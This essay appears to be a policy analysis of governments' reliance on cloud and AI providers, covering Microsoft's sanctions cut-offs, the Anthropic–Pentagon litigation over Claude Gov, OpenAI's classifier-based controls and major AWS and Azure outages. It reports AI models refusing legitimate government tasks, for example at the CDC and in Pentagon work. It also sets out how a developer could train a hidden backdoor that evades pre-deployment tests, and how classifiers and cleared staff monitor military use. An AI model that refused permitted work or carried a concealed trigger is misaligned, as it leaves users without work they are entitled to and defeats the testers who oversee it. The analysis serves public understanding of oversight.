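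In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president in Britain, told MPs that it was "the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's". He compared the court to Parliament's own IT department, which decides who can use parliamentary email. The exchange is in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

Microsoft later apologised to Parliament for an "inaccuracy" in this testimony and asked to correct it, according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarises a report in The Register. It now seems most likely that Microsoft disabled the account after discussing it with the court. Satariano and Smialek (2025) had reported much the same in the New York Times that June, and added that Microsoft had since changed its policy.

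The rest of the court kept its Microsoft services but had reason to worry about losing them. According to the Justice Info article *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, Washington had sanctioned eleven court officials by December 2025 and was considering sanctions on the whole institution. Court staff had been backing up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with them. Benjamin Thorne, who studies the court's use of technology at the University of Reading, thinks institution-wide sanctions would "bring things to a halt".

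On 31 October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a company owned by the German state. It was still using Microsoft in 2026, and it is unclear how far the change has gone. Replacing Office would not end the court's reliance on American companies. The prosecutor's office manages evidence on RelativityOne, a cloud service from a Chicago company, under a five-year contract worth $2.5m, and uses another American company's cloud for its central store of evidence.

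### A European sanction on an Indian refinery

Sanctions often leave a provider unsure exactly what it is allowed to do. Because the penalties are severe, it may cut off more than the law requires, which lawyers call overcompliance. The Dutch government, which hosts the ICC, has been talking to the court's suppliers to prevent this. Nayara Energy accused Microsoft of similar overcompliance in July 2025.

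Nayara owns a refinery that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The European Union added Nayara to its sanctions against Russia on 18 July, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it. Within ten days Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara, including Outlook email and Teams. Nayara said this also blocked access to its own data, even though it had fully paid for its licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

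Nayara, an Indian company, argued that neither Indian law nor the law of Microsoft's home country, the United States, justified the suspension. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) quotes Nayara as blaming Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the European sanctions. Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for temporary email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. It also petitioned the Delhi High Court, alleging breach of contract.

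The court issued a notice to Microsoft on Monday 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services on Wednesday, before the hearing. Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the case in its favour, but Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara withdrew its petition once the services were back. The court therefore never decided whether the sanctions justified the cut-off, although it allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred.

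Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reports that Microsoft said it was still in discussions with the EU. The sanctions had not changed in those two days. Microsoft may have concluded that they did not require a suspension, or decided that conflict with an Indian court was the bigger risk.

Nayara had to cut production at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The case is better evidence of how quickly a provider can interrupt a company's communications than of how much damage the interruption does.

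### Acting on a name or on a use

The table compares the three cut-offs with Nimbus, where there has been no reported cut-off.

| Case | Who decided | On what information | Law or contract | How fast | What the customer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli Ministry of Defence | Microsoft | A press investigation, then Microsoft's business records | Microsoft's terms of service | 50 days after the Guardian's report | Reportedly moved the data within days; later moved more work to Amazon and Google |
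| Project Nimbus | Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the right to decide | Not applicable | The Nimbus contract | Not applicable | Still uses both providers |
| ICC prosecutor | The US government imposed the sanctions; Microsoft probably disabled the account | Khan's name on a sanctions list | US sanctions law | Between February and mid-May 2025 | Khan moved to Proton Mail; the court chose OpenDesk |
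| Nayara Energy | Microsoft | Nayara's name on a sanctions list | Microsoft's reading of EU sanctions | Within ten days; service back two days after the court's notice | Used Rediff, sued, then returned to Microsoft |

Microsoft needed only a name to act on sanctions. Enforcing its own terms against the Israeli ministry required finding out what the ministry was doing, which took two reviews and help from journalists. Customer checks based on ownership, like those in the November 2026 chip rule, are therefore much easier for providers to apply than a ban on mass surveillance. But providers can't use them to tell a customer's harmful work from its useful work. Khan lost an email account because of the court's investigations, though Microsoft had not complained about how Khan used it.

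The customers also differed in how they could object. Nayara could sue in its own country and had its services back within days. The Israeli ministry could make its case to Microsoft, but probably gained more from having time to copy its data. Khan had less room to bargain, because Microsoft would have risked criminal penalties by restoring the account while the sanctions applied.

Berger argues that a provider's power to stop surveillance can be valuable. An intelligence agency under pressure to prevent the next attack is unlikely to restrain itself, and courts tend to defer to governments on national security. The company that supplies the infrastructure may be one of the few outsiders able to refuse. Berger also sees dangers. It is unclear whether a company that objects to surveillance on Azure should also object to the same agency using Word or Windows. Agencies that fear a sudden cut-off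 may also stop relying on private providers. Berger suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say in such decisions.

The Azure case is only limited evidence that providers will act as a check. Unit 8200 had used Azure for about three years before Microsoft intervened. Employees and investors had been pressing the company over its Israeli military work, and protesters had occupied Smith's office. Without the newspaper report and that pressure, Microsoft might have left the service running.

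Providers also have a commercial reason not to cut off customers. Milward told MPs that if Microsoft willingly did so, it "would not have a business for very long", and that the company was prepared to defend government customers in American courts. This promise would be less useful where sanctions make it a crime to keep the service running during the lawsuit.

### What stays out of public view

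All three cut-offs involve Microsoft, so they are poor evidence of how AWS or Google would behave. They became public because journalists had sources or because the customer sued. Other disputes may never surface. After the October 2023 attack, for example, Israel asked Microsoft for emergency help beyond its normal contract, and the company approved some requests and refused others. The public knows about those refusals only because Microsoft disclosed them. A provider might also get a ministry to stop something by privately threatening to suspend its account, and this successful enforcement would leave no public trace. The three known cases therefore cannot show how often providers act against governments or decide not to.

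None of the cases shows what an American provider would do if the customer were the US government. A company willing to disable part of a foreign ministry's service might be much less willing to do the same to the Pentagon, because it depends heavily on Washington for contracts and export licences.

The cases also provide little evidence about control over AI in particular. Microsoft disabled AI services for the Israeli ministry along with storage, but it has not published a list of the affected models or said how the ministry used them. It also did not examine the recordings, so it cannot say how much surveillance its action prevented. Public estimates of the effect come mainly from Israeli officials, who had good reason to understate it.

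## Who controls an AI model inside a classified cloud

When a newspaper accused an Israeli military unit of misusing Azure, Microsoft could at least check its own billing records and emails. A company that makes an AI model but leaves the hosting to others may not have even those records. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, described how much control they keep over models that the US military runs on classified cloud systems. Anthropic told two courts that it has almost no control after handing over a model, while OpenAI said publicly that it keeps a good deal.

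Both companies had a reason to describe their control over their models as they did. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic needed to show that it could not interfere with its model. OpenAI had just signed a contract with the Pentagon and needed to show that it could prevent abuses. Anthropic's account has been tested more, because the company gave it under oath and the government had a chance to contradict it.

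### How Claude reached the Pentagon

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts about Anthropic and Claude, its family of large language models. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. In its complaint, Anthropic said Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

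Anthropic trains the model and gives a copy to the Pentagon or a defence contractor. A cloud provider supplies the computers, and the contractor may build software that sends requests to the model. If an analyst asks for a summary of intercepted messages, the request goes to the copy on the government's system, and the answer comes back without passing through Anthropic.

### Two forbidden uses

Anthropic's ordinary usage policy was too strict for the Pentagon, so the company wrote a looser one. By January 2026 the looser policy allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike.

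In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted a term allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records and use a model to compile a profile of everyone in them, and a contract that forbade only unlawful uses would not prevent this.

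The Pentagon objected that Congress and the courts already limit what it may do, and that a supplier should not add more limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander could reasonably dislike having to call a software company during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

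On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that Claude is dangerous to national security, while using the Act would imply that it is essential.

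Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March.

### Pressure through the contractors

Hegseth's announcement also forbade anyone doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have covered the cloud providers, including AWS and Google, which hold two of the four places on the Pentagon's main cloud contract. AWS also hosts Claude for its other customers, so it would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Most companies cannot rent out as many AI chips as a frontier developer needs, so losing both AWS and Google could have threatened Anthropic's whole business.

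In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic replied that the law applied only to the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. Lin later agreed that Hegseth had exceeded his authority. But before any court ruled, the announcement had prompted more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers to contact it with worries about the designation, and defence contractors had begun to assess whether they could do without Claude.

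Civilian agencies cut off Claude within days, without Anthropic's help. The General Services Administration removed Anthropic's models from USAi, its AI service for agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months, presumably because contractors had built Claude into systems it was still using.

### Anthropic's account of its own powers

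Anthropic gave evidence to Lin's court that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after the Pentagon deploys it. It also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The two prohibitions are therefore contractual promises that Anthropic cannot technically enforce, and it has no direct way to find out whether someone has broken them.

The deployed model also does not change by itself. Ordinary software can receive a small update overnight, but Anthropic says it has to train a new Claude model to replace the old one completely. Before the Pentagon deploys a new model, the cloud provider and the Pentagon both take part in testing it. Testers send it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

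In April, Anthropic made the same argument to the federal appeals court in Washington in a 96-page filing, Newsday reported. The government did not rebut the technical evidence in Lin's court, which makes that evidence fairly strong on remote access to Claude Gov, though it does not fully settle what a developer can do to a model before delivery.

### What the Pentagon feared

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo he wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

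During the lawsuit, the government backed away from the claim about remote interference. It accepted that Anthropic has no backdoor into deployed models and that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. But it still argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivering it.

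That fear is harder to dismiss, because training determines how a model responds and no set of test prompts can cover every situation. A developer could in theory train a model to perform well in ordinary tests and badly under some rare condition, such as a request that mentions a particular country, and the cloud provider's tests might miss it. But the government conceded that this is true of every developer's models, so the fear does not explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The government said it did so because it no longer trusted the company.

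Anthropic also openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The appeals court gave this training much more weight than the idea of secret sabotage. The refusals still work on a classified network that Anthropic can't access, so the company's training choices can affect a military operation it doesn't know about.

The Pentagon also pointed to an actual operation. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned Claude's use in it while talking to a military software supplier. The record does not show whether the executive doubted the model's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the work, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object. The incident shows that information about operations can reach a developer through its business partners, even when its software sends none back.

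### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One law, passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary keep risky suppliers out of national security systems. Lin heard the challenge to the designation under that law in San Francisco, along with challenges to Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

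On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had no reasonable basis for calling it a supply chain risk. The order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Lin relied heavily on what officials did at the time. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Officials who truly expected sabotage would probably not have kept negotiating with Anthropic or moved toward using its new model.

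The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Katsas noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

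The appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It accepted that there were risks on both sides but thought the president and the defence secretary should decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

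Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion. She therefore did not need to decide whether the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

### Why the judges disagreed

Part of the difference comes from the laws. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so a court can apply it to an American supplier without calling that supplier an adversary. It is harder to settle what "manipulate" means. In a broad sense, a developer manipulates a model's design whenever it trains the model to refuse something. But if the word is read in light of nearby words such as "sabotage"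 and "maliciously", an openly stated restriction hardly counts as manipulation.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats. The objection has force because nearly every commercial model refuses some requests, so on the broadest reading of the ruling, the Pentagon could treat any of their developers as a supply chain risk. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

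The courts also read the same timeline differently. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the Pentagon had given it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. In his view, only the refusal of the contract term led to the exclusion. Lin replied, in effect, that the restrictions had also been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that officials raised that possibility only after the dispute reached the newspapers. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism, so the timing alone cannot show which of them provoked Hegseth. Lin also had the language of Michael's memo as evidence. She had to judge a much wider set of penalties as well, and a ban on all business with military contractors looks more like punishment than a decision not to buy a product.

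Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is the best argument for the Pentagon's position because it does not assume that Anthropic has hostile intentions. It supports buying from another supplier, which Lin allowed, but it is less clear that it supports labelling Anthropic a security risk.

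The rulings leave Anthropic barred from Pentagon work under the 2018 law, while the wider bans remain blocked. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

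### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February, the same day Hegseth announced that he would exclude Anthropic. It published parts of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. But the contract lets the Pentagon use its system "for all lawful purposes", the kind of term Anthropic had refused.

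OpenAI says it can enforce its limits on how the models are used because of how it will deliver them. The models will run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI operates. The stack includes classifiers that check for signs of forbidden uses, and OpenAI can update them. Engineers with security clearances will work with the government, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms.

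The contract's wording gives less protection than the list of forbidden uses suggests. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it might be able to relax this limit. OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules as they stand today. That is plausible for one Pentagon directive, which the published text cites by its January 2023 date, but the text gives no date for "applicable law" or "Department policy".

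After criticism of the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a paragraph on 2 March under which the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covers personal data bought from companies, which closes much of the gap in the location-records example. But it applies only to deliberate tracking, and one of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

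OpenAI also argues that cloud-only hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model running on the weapon itself. That is right for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link. The argument is less convincing for a system in a command centre, where a cloud model could choose targets and send instructions to weapons over a network. Protection would then have to come from the classifiers, the staff or the contract.

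In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so his remark is weak evidence about how well the system works. OpenAI criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. That criticism matches Anthropic's own evidence about Claude Gov.

### The same cloud with different software in it

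The two accounts seem to conflict because "cloud" only describes where the computers are, while control over the model depends on who runs the software around it. Anthropic hands over a copy of Claude, and others operate it. OpenAI says it will keep operating part of the system and use its own classifiers to check how the Pentagon uses the model. A cloud provider can host either arrangement on identical machines.

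The table compares them with an ordinary commercial service, using the newest Claude models on AWS's Bedrock as the example.

| | Claude on Bedrock | Claude Gov at the Pentagon | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer read prompts? | No; AWS keeps them for up to 30 days and its staff may review them | No | Not stated in the published terms |
| Automated checks | Can flag requests and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score but cannot intervene | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
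| Who tests or approves changes? | AWS and Anthropic decide which models to offer | The cloud provider and the Pentagon test each new model | OpenAI updates its classifiers; the Pentagon's part is not stated |
| Can the developer stop use? | It can set conditions of access or withdraw the model | Not remotely, once the model is in place | OpenAI says it could end the contract after a breach |

OpenAI's arrangement gives it more power over the daily use of its models than Anthropic had. A classifier that can block a request could interrupt a military operation, which Claude Gov's monitoring could not do, and this is close to what worried the D.C. Circuit majority. If the Pentagon's main concern had been technical interference, it would have had more reason to worry about OpenAI than about Anthropic. The Pentagon may have accepted the classifiers because OpenAI had agreed to allow all lawful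 uses, so it expected them not to block lawful work. The two companies' contract terms explain the Pentagon's choice better than their technology does.

### Who sees a flagged request

On a commercial service, someone outside the customer's organisation may see signs of misuse, as AWS staff can with the newest Claude models on Bedrock. Non-government customers can also avoid that review, for example by choosing an older model.

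Under a special government arrangement called Claude Gov, the Pentagon got a looser usage policy and a safeguard that scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so the safeguard can have an effect only if someone at the Pentagon, its contractor or the cloud provider reads them. If analysts used Claude to monitor Americans on a large scale, the warning might therefore reach only the organisation doing the monitoring, or a company it pays.

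There are good reasons for such exemptions. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The refusals may well have involved diseases, because Anthropic blocks help with biological weapons and a legitimate question about a dangerous virus can resemble a harmful one. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to give the CDC suitable access. Classified work poses a further difficulty because a provider's ordinary reviewers are not allowed to read secret prompts.

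OpenAI's cleared staff could in principle solve that difficulty, since they could look at a flagged request without breaking secrecy rules. But a clearance does not entitle someone to see every secret, and an employee who found a forbidden use might be unable to describe it to OpenAI's management, so the company might not know that it had grounds to use its right to end the contract.

### What would settle the question

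For Anthropic, the most useful evidence would be the results of the tests that the Pentagon and the cloud provider ran on Claude Gov. They would show how often Claude Gov refused legitimate military tasks, which matters more to the D.C. Circuit's reasoning than refusals by the commercial model at the CDC. The contracts between Anthropic and its partners would also help, because a developer with no remote switch might still be able to make a partner withdraw the model. That would be a slower form of control than the one the Pentagon feared.

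For OpenAI, a few facts about the working system would show whether its control is real:

- whether the classifiers can block a request or only record it
- who holds the administrator's access to them, and whether the Pentagon or the cloud provider can turn them off
- whether OpenAI can update them without the government's approval
- what cleared staff can see, and whom they can tell
- who decides if OpenAI and the Pentagon disagree about whether a use is lawful.

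The last of these matters most, because the Pentagon's lawyers and OpenAI's could reach different conclusions about the same request. If the Pentagon's view prevails, the classifiers mainly enforce the Pentagon's reading of the law. If OpenAI's view prevails, the company has the kind of veto that Hegseth said no supplier should hold.

An inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could get most of this information without seeing the content of any operation. The cloud provider would be a useful witness, since it hosts the software and would normally have a record of who changed it.

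## Outages and the remedies for depending on one provider

A government can lose its cloud services without anyone deciding to cut it off. In October 2025, AWS and Microsoft had large failures nine days apart, and both disrupted public bodies in Britain. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from the two companies. AWS promises a public report on failures with "broad and significant customer impact", so large failures are much better documented than small ones.

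### How AWS lost an address

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Other computers look up DynamoDB's addresses through the Domain Name System. These addresses change constantly as AWS adds and removes machines, so software updates them. A program called the Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry out the plans and run in separate places so that updates continue if one copy fails.

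On the morning of 20 October, UK time, two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then met unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check.
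4. The second Enactor was clearing out old plans, and deleted the one that the first had just put into use.

From 7.48am the entry contained no addresses, and none of the Enactors could repair it. Engineers found the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 10.25am.

By then the failure had spread to the system that starts new virtual servers. This system holds a temporary lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. Existing virtual servers kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on machines whose leases had expired. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which restored the leases by 1.28pm.

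New servers then started before receiving their network settings. Automated checks kept marking working machines as faulty and taking them out of service, until engineers switched off part of that automation at 5.36pm. The event ended at 10.20pm, about fourteen and a half hours after it began, although AWS did not finish repairing some customers' data warehouses until noon the next day.

The benefits agency's ten-day training run might have survived all this if it needed no replacement servers and none of the failed services. A website that adds servers as visitors arrive in the morning would have had much more trouble.

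### Why a fault in Virginia reached British departments

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage affected the Home Office, the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, the Department for Work and Pensions and HM Revenue & Customs, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025). People trying to log in to the Government Gateway, which taxpayers use to file returns, got error messages from about 9.30am (Scott, *What does the AWS outage mean for Making Tax Digital?*, 2025).

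Computer Weekly's *Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office* asked why a British tax service needed a data centre in Virginia. In the House of Lords, Viscount Stansgate asked whether the operators of the affected sites had known where their data was. The minister, Lord Leong, replied that most businesses and the government know AWS has a large market share (Parallel Parliament, 2025), which did not answer the question.

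One possible explanation, based on AWS's report, is that some functions in other regions relied on Northern Virginia. As a result, some customers elsewhere temporarily could not log in to manage their services. Customers also had trouble opening technical support requests for almost three hours. AWS had moved its support centre to another region as planned, but faulty account data then locked out legitimate users. The report does not name government customers, so it cannot show which of these problems, if any, affected HMRC.

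The government could not easily have worked out its exposure beforehand. It had no data on how its cloud use was divided between suppliers, according to Briefly's *UK politicians to draft outage blueprint after AWS calamity*. Officials were building a cloud dashboard that was supposed to provide this data.

### Failures at Microsoft

An accidental configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure Front Door from 15:45 UTC on 29 October until 00:05 the next morning, according to Parametrix's *Azure AFD Outage* (2025). Azure Front Door receives requests for customers' websites at locations around the world and passes them to the servers that run those websites. The failure affected Microsoft 365, thousands of other companies' websites and the portal where customers manage Azure (InfoQ (2025)). Mintlify's *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage* (2025), an unsigned summary, lists the Scottish Parliament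 and Heathrow Airport among those affected.

Microsoft then blocked configuration changes to Front Door until 5 November while it added safeguards. A customer that wanted to reroute its web traffic that week would have had to do so outside Front Door.

The two failures call for different precautions. AWS customers who kept live copies of their DynamoDB tables in another region could still use those copies. But Front Door failed worldwide, so a website behind it would have been disrupted even if its owner had servers in two Azure regions.

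On 29 September 2026, a failure in Microsoft's Sweden Central region directly disrupted AI services. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes almost six hours of slow and failed requests to Azure OpenAI and related services. At a busy time of day, Microsoft updated an internal program that stores copies of customers' account settings, and the update wiped the copies. Two other defects then made the program fetch the settings from a central service for most requests, which raised traffic there to about 20 times the normal level. Under this load, many machines could not reach their database, so automated checks kept restarting them. Engineers spent hours trying to fix the problem by adding machines and memory before they found the faulty check.

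Azure OpenAI customers can let Microsoft process their requests in one region, across a wider zone or anywhere in the world. The wider options let Microsoft send requests elsewhere when a region fails. An agency that confined its work to Sweden for legal reasons would have needed to arrange its own backup.

A failure the next evening affected networking in at least 33 Azure regions, including one in Britain, for nearly six hours. Some customers temporarily lost the private connections between their sites and Azure because an update restarted the backup gateway before the main one was ready. Microsoft concluded that customers could have done nothing to avoid or reduce the effects.

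### Drone strikes on data centres

Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centres on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran. AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and in some places water used to fight the fires caused more damage. The attacks disrupted services including banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

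After drones struck its data centres in the UAE, AWS expected a long recovery and advised customers to move their workloads to other regions (Tech Newsday, *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*, 2026). A ministry required to keep its data inside the country would have had to break that rule to follow the advice. Such rules are meant to protect a government's data from foreign courts, but in a war they can leave all its records within range of the same drones.

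The effect on government AI is unclear. The American military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work, according to the newsletter article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

### What outages cost

The British government did not know the cost of the October AWS failure when Parliament asked. Commuri's prize essay from March 2026 cites Parametrix, a company that sells insurance against outages, which put the losses at $500m to $650m. The essay converts this into $37m to $43m an hour over about 15 hours, although $500m divided by 15 is $33m. Its estimate rises to about $55m an hour when it includes lost productivity and other indirect effects.

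The essay then estimates annual "GDP-at-risk" from cloud outages, which rises from $20bn in 2020 to $55bn in 2025 and to between $115bn and $140bn in 2030. The estimate is based on forecasts of American economic growth, the share of the economy that depends on the cloud, and a factor for how much harder the cloud becomes to replace each year. These figures are much larger than the hourly rate implies. The essay counts a little over 150 hours of significant outages in 2025, which at $55m an hour comes to about $8bn. Commuri describes the GDP-at-risk figures as a proxy for cloud-dependent activity, not as forecasts of losses. They also cover the whole American economy, so they do not measure any government's exposure.

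For governments, Commuri proposes an index:

exposure = D × C × L

D is the share of essential government functions on commercial clouds, C is the largest provider's share of the government's cloud use, and L measures how hard it would be to leave that provider. Each runs from 0 to 1. The score is their product, so a government that could easily leave its provider scores low even if it uses that provider for everything.

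| Country | D | C | L | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| France | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| United Kingdom | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Denmark | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

Commuri calls a country "structurally vulnerable" if it scores above 0.25, and Britain only just does. If its largest provider had 50 per cent of government cloud use, the score would be 0.24 and Britain would drop to the category below. The 55 per cent share used in the essay is a guess, so the label is also a guess. The essay is also unreliable about the October failure, which it dates to 25 October. It says HMRC's tax portal was down for 15 hours, but that is roughly the length of the whole AWS event, and there is no public record of HMRC's own downtime.

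Commuri's point about insurance is better supported. Commuri reports that insurers covered only 5 to 15 per cent of the losses in seven large outages between 2020 and 2025. Insurance works by pooling risks that seldom occur together, but a failure at a hyperscaler affects thousands of policyholders at once. Commuri suggests a state-backed fund like the one Britain uses for terrorism. Such a fund could compensate companies for lost sales, but it would not help people whose benefit payments arrived late.

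### Why AI is harder to move

When the European Commission investigated AWS and Azure, it pointed to how much AI tools and partnerships influence customers' choice of cloud (The Next Web, 2026). An agency that wants a particular model or the newest chips has fewer providers to choose from than one that only wants storage.

Scarce chips also make it expensive to keep a backup. At the 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour, keeping 64 H100s permanently ready at another provider would cost the benefits agency about $2.8m a year (64 × $5 × 8,760 hours), to protect a training job that costs $77,000. If the agency waited for an emergency instead, it would be looking for chips at the same time as everyone else who had lost theirs.

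Software also ties customers to their provider. Google's and Amazon's own AI chips need different low-level software from Nvidia's. Common programming tools hide many of the differences, but engineers usually have to adjust and retest a model after moving it. Customers who adapt a developer's closed model on a provider's service generally cannot download the result, so if they leave, they have to adapt another model from the start. An AI system that looks up case files will also rely on the provider's databases, search tools and login system, all of which the customer would have to replace.

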